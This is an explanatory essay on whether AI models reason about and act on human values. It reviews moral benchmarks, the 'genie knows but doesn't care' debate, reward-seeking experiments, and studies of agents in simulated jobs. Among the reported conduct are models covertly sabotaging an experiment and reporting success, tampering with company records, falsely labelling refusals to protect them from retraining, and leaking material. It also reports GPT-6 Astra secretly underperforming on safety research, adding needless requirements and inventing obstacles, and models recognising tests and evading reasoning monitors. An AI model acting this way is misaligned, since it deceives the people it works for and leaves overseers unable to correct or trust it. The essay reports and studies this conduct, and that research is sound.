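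Delphi handled many changes of context sensibly. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong. But accuracy on cases drawn from the same collection as the training examples is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones, and the public soon submitted many unusual cases among over four million queries. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query on which Delphi made mistakes that people rarely make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's children: $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and only $15 billion was wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes how Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light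 because one is in a hurry.

Small changes in wording also affected Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6% of those about economic groups such as the poor and the homeless. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the errors on the first wording may come from its ambiguity, since "have the right" can also describe the world as it is, and in some countries people can't exercise these rights. Even so, anyone using Delphi to make decisions would have had to know which wording to use.

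Repairs took a lot of work and brought a modest gain. The researchers collected about 200,000 more answers to questions from the public, which cut the figure from 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, they added ten explicit moral principles, which improved accuracy on provocative questions by 3.7% but reduced it by 2% on ordinary ones.

Later general-purpose models did worse than Delphi on Delphi's own test. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. But the older GPT-3 went from 60.2% to 82.8% when its instructions included examples, so much of the gap probably came from unfamiliarity with the sort of answer the test required.

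Rewording a case can still change a model's moral judgement. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes language models as brittle and inconsistent when values conflict. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Wasson's models often changed their verdicts when the order of two stories changed. These faults are harder to notice than an odd remark about genocide, and a user who asks a question only once will not see them.

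### Testing the reasoning

Most tests of models' morality still resemble Delphi's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most check whether a model agrees with human verdicts on carefully prepared cases.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Google DeepMind researchers and others, explains why this is not enough. The paper separates moral performance from moral competence, and it raises two problems besides the risk that a model is only imitating moral reasoning. Real decisions involve many considerations at once, whose importance varies with the situation. A model used all over the world also serves people with different moral standards, so agreement with one group's verdicts can't be the test.

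*MoReBench* (2025) tests the reasoning itself. Its creators had 53 experts in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether a research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, with a weight for its importance. Another language model then checks which criteria a model's reasoning satisfies. The results for four models from 2025 were:

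| Model | Finds the relevant considerations | Weighs them logically | Helps resolve the dilemma | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 52% | 68% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 53% | 43% | 32% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 27% | 29% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 65% | 61% | 84% |

All four were best at avoiding harm, which a model can partly do by leaving things out. Scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict scores on *MoReBench* (correlations between −0.25 and 0.22), so skill in subjects with checkable answers doesn't seem to bring skill in moral reasoning. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because some release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and longer reasoning tends to satisfy more criteria.

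Zhu and Lazar think the test made models look worse than they are. Many criteria demanded one particular line of argument or combined several demands, although the experts had been instructed to avoid both. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke the rule about generality, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer. When Zhu and Lazar rescored the models' written answers, GPT-5.4 rose from 70% to 90%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 73% to 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 72% to 89%.

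They also asked models to write their own criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the points in the philosophers' lists, and models' lists usually included more points that the philosophers had missed than they left out.

But the rewritten test hardly distinguishes between models any more. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84%. Either small models reason about dilemmas almost as well as large ones, or the easier criteria give credit to any model that mentions the usual considerations. The second explanation seems more likely, because even a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists, while its answers to the dilemmas scored only 54% on the original criteria.

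It's also unclear what a good human score would be. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1. A model that scores well below 1 may therefore still reason as well as a philosopher writing at that length.

Tests of cultural coverage are further behind. Delphi correctly classified a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. *MoReBench* can't show whether newer models do better, since 83% of its experts came from the United States, Britain and Canada. It covers five Western theories of ethics, and models applied Kant's and Bentham's better than Aristotle's.

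Another benchmark, *MORU*, tests moral reasoning under uncertainty. GPT-5.2 scored highest (84.4%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest (67.6%). All the models did well at minimising harm and respecting people's autonomy, but were weak on intellectual humility and on taking precautions with unfamiliar kinds of being. Human writing contains less guidance about those beings than about lying or stealing.

### From conversation to work

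All these tests present the model with a problem labeled as moral. An assistant with access to someone's files has to notice the moral problem itself, usually while doing another task.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated jobs to look for serious failures, and they describe four.

In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro works in an AI laboratory and objects to an experiment on another model. After its manager overrules it, it secretly replaces a data file with zeros so that the experiment does nothing, then reports success. It admits this only when the manager asks directly.

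In the second, GPT-5.5 helps Marcus, who is closing his company. The files show that Marcus received a $35,000 payment and that a lawyer said not to send investors any figures yet. GPT-5.5 sends the figures to 11 investors, explains away the gap when one of them asks about it, and deletes the line that records the payment. It refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board minutes.

The third concerns models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether it had complied. They also told the graders that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away. Claude models often falsely answered that the model had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74% of cases, but in only 3% when the "compliant" label would have that effect instead.

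In the last case, Claude Opus 4.5 discovers that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers dismiss its concerns and release the result anyway. When the system blocks Claude's attempt to email outsiders, Claude gives the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helps her word a question about it for researchers at other companies.

| Conduct measured | High rate | Low rate |
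|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage of the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | Ten of 12 models, none |
| Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| False labels | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |
| Sending confidential material outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six of 13 models, none |

The last row leaves out coaching an employee, which Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count.

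These rates don't show how often such failures happen in real offices. The researchers were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they didn't find the version that would have made that model fail. Even zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs that the situation might be a test, although it sabotaged the experiment at about the same rate in the other eight.

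Comparing one model's behavior across tasks is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with Marcus's records, but it openly interfered with the laboratory experiment in 11 of 20 runs and gave false labels in 82% of cases. Grok 4.3 interfered in only 3 laboratory runs but tampered with the records in 19 of 20. An obedient model will look trustworthy under a good manager and dangerous under a dishonest one. A model that follows its own conscience may refuse to hide a fraud, then falsify a label for a cause it believes in. Testing either model in only one job would therefore give a misleading picture of how it would behave in the other.

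In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them, so a lack of relevant knowledge does not fully explain the models' failures. In another run it went too far the other way, warning the investors from Marcus's own laptop after he had told it to stop. A question about whether to hide a payment mentions the payment directly, whereas on the laptop GPT-5.5 had to connect a line in a spreadsheet, a lawyer's note and an investor's email while doing another task. Good conduct in conversation therefore extends to such work only some of the time.

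### Which kind of breadth?

The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts* and the defence of models' scores on *MoReBench*, thinks people underrate how far models have come. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he calls them "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He suggests giving a capable model any personal dilemma or public policy question and comparing its answer with what most people would say.

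Some evidence supports this. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's explanations of why acts were wrong more highly than other people's, especially for acts that harmed someone. According to Zhu and Lazar, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also found that models reasoned about morality at least as well as people under favourable conditions. In Strimling's study, GPT-4.5 estimated everyday norms more accurately than any of the 555 American participants. The same model can advise a nurse in Manila about a patient's secret and a landlord in Lagos about late rent, and few people could do both well.

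People's moral behavior is also uneven. A nurse may be patient with strangers and short with her own children, and an honest accountant may cheat at golf. In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) ask what it would take to measure how good a person is in general. Lynch and colleagues didn't test human assistants in the Marcus scenario, and some people would surely have deleted the line too.

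The optimists mostly mean breadth of *coverage*, the range of subjects, professions and cultures on which a model can answer sensibly. Leading models are already broader than any individual in this sense, although their coverage of cultures outside the English-speaking world needs much better testing. The sceptics mean breadth of *conduct*, the range of situations in which one agent notices what matters and acts on it without being prompted. Evidence of broad coverage can't settle whether machines have this second kind of breadth. Lazar makes a similar distinction between understanding reasons and being disposed to act on them, and says his own work has mostly been about understanding.

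Machines might still learn breadth of conduct about as fast as AlphaZero learned chess. Simulated offices like Marcus's could give a model almost unlimited practice, and a second model could grade every run within seconds. But those grades may be less reliable than the result of a chess game, which is settled by the rules. The graders in Lynch's third experiment changed their answers when the intended use of those answers conflicted with their preferences, and a more exact definition of compliance reduced the Claude models' false labels only to between 7% and 23%.

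## Does a machine that knows human values act on them?

A machine can know what people value and still act against it. Experiments in 2026 found, for example, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do whatever it believes will earn a high score, even when it knows that its users or developers want something else. Such a model behaves well as long as the scores reward good behaviour, so finding out why it behaves well can take much longer than training it.

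### The genie that doesn't care

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. In one of his examples, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. The AI may understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

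Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the argument its best-known name in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Critics had asked why a superintelligent machine wouldn't work out what people mean by their instructions and do that. Bensinger answered that by the time the machine understands human values, it already has other goals and no reason to give them up, which is close to Bostrom's worry about raising a machine like a child.

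This argument is partly about timing, and language models reverse the order that Bensinger assumed. They learn about human values in pretraining, before developers shape their conduct, so developers can draw on that knowledge, although a model may still not act on it.

### What had the pessimists claimed?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He discussed a talk in which Soares used the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. If a program gets 1 point for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one, the flood doesn't lower its score. A better score would subtract points for flooding, subtract many more if somebody died, and include more other things than anyone could list.

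Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge such outcomes about as well as most people, so anyone who wanted a score that reflected human values could get a fairly good one by asking the model. He argued that MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify human values in a usable form, and that this had turned out to be much easier. He didn't claim MIRI had thought that AI would never understand human values, and he agreed that making an AI care about them was a different problem.

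Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always been talking about what an AI would want, not what it could predict. Yudkowsky also objected to how people read his parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a device called the Outcome Pump that alters probabilities to make a chosen outcome happen. The user has a "regret button" for protection, and the device makes any future in which he presses it extremely unlikely. Then a burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button, which satisfies the device's instructions exactly. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. Yudkowsky meant the parable to be about how much information a wish has to contain before it is safe.

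The replies are right that being able to judge outcomes well doesn't give a machine good aims. But Barnett's narrower point still holds, because a programmer can now get much of that information from a trained model instead of writing it by hand. How useful this is depends on how hard a machine searches for outcomes that the model will rate highly. Over-optimisation of reward models suggests that GPT-4's judgement could be good enough to check ordinary plans but fail as the goal of a much more capable machine, which would find the cases that GPT-4 gets wrong.

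*Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on the blog LessWrong, gives another reason for caution. It describes language models as the easiest version of the alignment problem, because a model without effective long-term memory only has to keep to its values until its context resets.

### Easy to learn, but easy to care about?

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, and Quintin Pope made a more ambitious case in an essay from late 2023, "AI is easy to control". They reasoned roughly as follows:

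1. Almost everyone in a society understands its values, and children learn them within a few years, so the values can't be very complicated. Science can be, because specialists divide it between them.
2. A model will therefore learn human values early in training, before it is capable enough to deceive its trainers.
3. Training can adjust every connection in the network, so it can make the model act on those values while it is still harmless.

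Pope and Belrose concluded that the risk of human extinction from AI is about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

The early appearance of moral distinctions in OLMo supports the second step, at least for simple cases. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, similarly argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs have to grasp early on what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" to learn from human writing. He thinks this makes it less certain that their motives will be alien to ours.

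The third step is the weak one, because a machine can judge human values well without caring about them. Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that an AI will easily predict what people want, but will care about things that match what people want only under the conditions of its training. In his version of the evolution argument, the inventors of birth control understood reproduction but wanted other things more than descendants.

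The comparison with children has the same weakness. Bo, the imaginary machine that steals only when nobody is watching, could learn the rule against stealing as early as Ada does and explain it just as well. Pretraining also teaches a model about examiners, inspectors and the people who try to impress them, so the model learns both the concept of doing what is right and the concept of doing what gets rewarded. Later training could strengthen either.

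Some of the disagreement may come from people having different machines in mind. One commenter on Byrnes's article is very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worries about systems that are much smarter, and can't tell which of these Belrose and Pope meant.

### Setting the grader against the user

In reinforcement learning, a grader is whatever scores the model's outputs. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that tries to serve users and a model that tries to score well with the grader will behave identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour.

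Their simplest experiment uses a trivial matter of style. A Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension", and both work. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions. They produced a matching set in which users prefer loops.
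2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted the comprehensions.

The model is following the grader's preference if the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, and the users' preference if it writes fewer.

The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences, because a model may otherwise assume that everyone agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned only that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers also avoided telling the model directly what the grader wanted, because when they tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style.

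To check the method, they trained three models, one to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes a further check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one model, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other had picked up cheating less thoroughly, and its gap grew much less.

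The researchers then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during the run.

In another experiment the choice mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turned out to be impossible without the tool. One set of documents described leaders who want honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences.

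| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. Ignorance can't easily explain the 87%, because the same documents described leaders who wanted honesty.

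These snapshots differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had gone through safety training. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or o3's training may have been unusual in some way that outsiders can't inspect.

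A model can also seek reward in some situations and not in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst-designed tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Outside graded tasks, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", behaved no worse than ordinary Claude and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help by adding a message that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Its refusals without these cues show that it could tell the request was wrong. The bad conduct spread mainly to anything that looked like a graded task, rather than to unrelated subjects as in emergent misalignment.

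### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

When reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, it also spreads any trait those outputs happen to share. For a small amount of training,

change in a trait's frequency ≈ *b* × covariance of the trait with the score.

As before, *b* measures how strongly the training favours high scores. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait score better than outputs without it. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, and those answers score 0.1 higher on average than the rest. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021, so if *b* is 1, the share of flattering answers rises by about two percentage points.

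Biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested it on a small simulated learner with a trait that had no effect on its score. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones, almost exactly as the equation predicted. Training couldn't change a trait that no action displayed.

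Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested it against real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

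A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model is at first 1,000 times as likely to use a habit suited to the current kind of task as to work out what the grader wants. Each round of practice multiplies the weight on that task's habit by *e* (about 2.7) and the weight on working out what the grader wants by only √*e*, but the second gain applies to every kind of task.

- With 20 rounds on one kind of task, the odds in favour of the habit become 1,000 × *e*²⁰ / *e*¹⁰, or about 22 million to 1.
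- With 20 rounds spread over ten kinds of task, each habit gets only two rounds. The odds become 1,000 × *e*² / *e*¹⁰ ≈ 0.34, so the model is about three times as likely to work out what the grader wants.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reached a similar result with its own toy model. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it was at the start.

Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun because an agent that had only learned to run right would fail some levels, so its scores could reveal the problem. Reward-seeking doesn't lower a model's score in any environment where the model correctly guesses what the grader will reward, so adding more environments doesn't reveal it.

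But serving the user also works on almost every task, so variety should favour it over narrow habits too. Which of the two general strategies the model learns then depends on which it was more inclined towards at the start, and on how often the grader rewards something users don't want. Every task that rewards cheating gives reward-seeking an advantage, so fixing such tasks may matter more than adding new ones.

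### Worse work on safety research

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Researchers had noticed it adding unnecessary requirements, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*), one project to study sabotage by AI made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

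OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as AI safety research or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

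OpenAI then looked for the cause by leaving out certain runs and measuring the gap again.

| Runs left out | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where its reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore accompanied most of the gap but may not have caused it. Training could have produced the doubts and the poor work together, or Astra could have written the doubts to justify something it was going to do anyway. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that, in some tests, one grader used in that training rated secret withholding more favourably than open refusal or full help. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was responsible.

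The doubts make the behaviour hard to classify, because some of the tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, would trouble a conscientious person. A model that refused to do this might be acting on a human value. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says that Astra is uncomfortable with such work, and that this is different from a grand plan to obstruct safety research. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

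Nanda's point seems decisive about the secrecy, whatever the motive. If the doubts caused the poor work, Astra acted on a concern about harm and ignored a concern for honesty. It might then pass a test that measured only whether it avoided helping with risky research, but look incompetent on a programming test. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, partly because telling Astra to be careful increased the gap by half. It found no evidence in Astra's written reasoning of a strategy to hide its abilities or hold back safety research, but it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down.

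### How long does it take to find out?

Fine-tuning a model on Kutasov's three million tokens of advice would probably take a few hours. Finding out what a model has learned takes longer. OpenAI first noticed Astra's behaviour on 20 August, and when it published its report eleven weeks later, it still did not know the cause.

One difficulty in checking whether a machine acts on the values it knows is that failures can be rare. In OpenAI's own daily use, Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to withhold help secretly in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. A checker would have to examine about 1,200 safety requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and about 14,000 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming that the two rates differ. Those figures assume that the checker recognises every case, but OpenAI's monitors had not flagged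 most of the sessions that first worried its researchers.

Testing takes even longer if the model can tell when it's being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 0.25% of cases, but it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. The checker then needs 12,000 tests instead of 1,200. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough, just as Bo's parents would learn nothing from watching him more often. The checker usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises, because it can recognise one without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

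Models that are aware of being tested can look worse in tests than they do in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This may be because they took the tests to be about getting past obstacles. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But to correct a test score for awareness, a developer needs evidence from real use to know whether awareness raised or lowered it.

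Gathering such evidence takes time, and the model's failures may affect people in the meantime. OpenAI tries to shorten the wait by having new models continue real past conversations, with another model simulating the files and tools. The model being tested can still recognize the simulation from its inconsistencies. OpenAI also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing the situation after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Searching finds failures faster than waiting for them, but a model may still have failures when the search finds none.

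Højmark's method avoids part of the problem because it can work even when the model knows it is being tested, as long as the model acts on what it believes about the grader. But each comparison requires thousands of documents and two fine-tuned copies of the model, and it covers only the kinds of task the researchers choose.

The checks also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence about one generation may not be enough for its successor. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A developer can reuse a constitution and training conversations for a new model, but has to make the tests more convincing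 and run them again.
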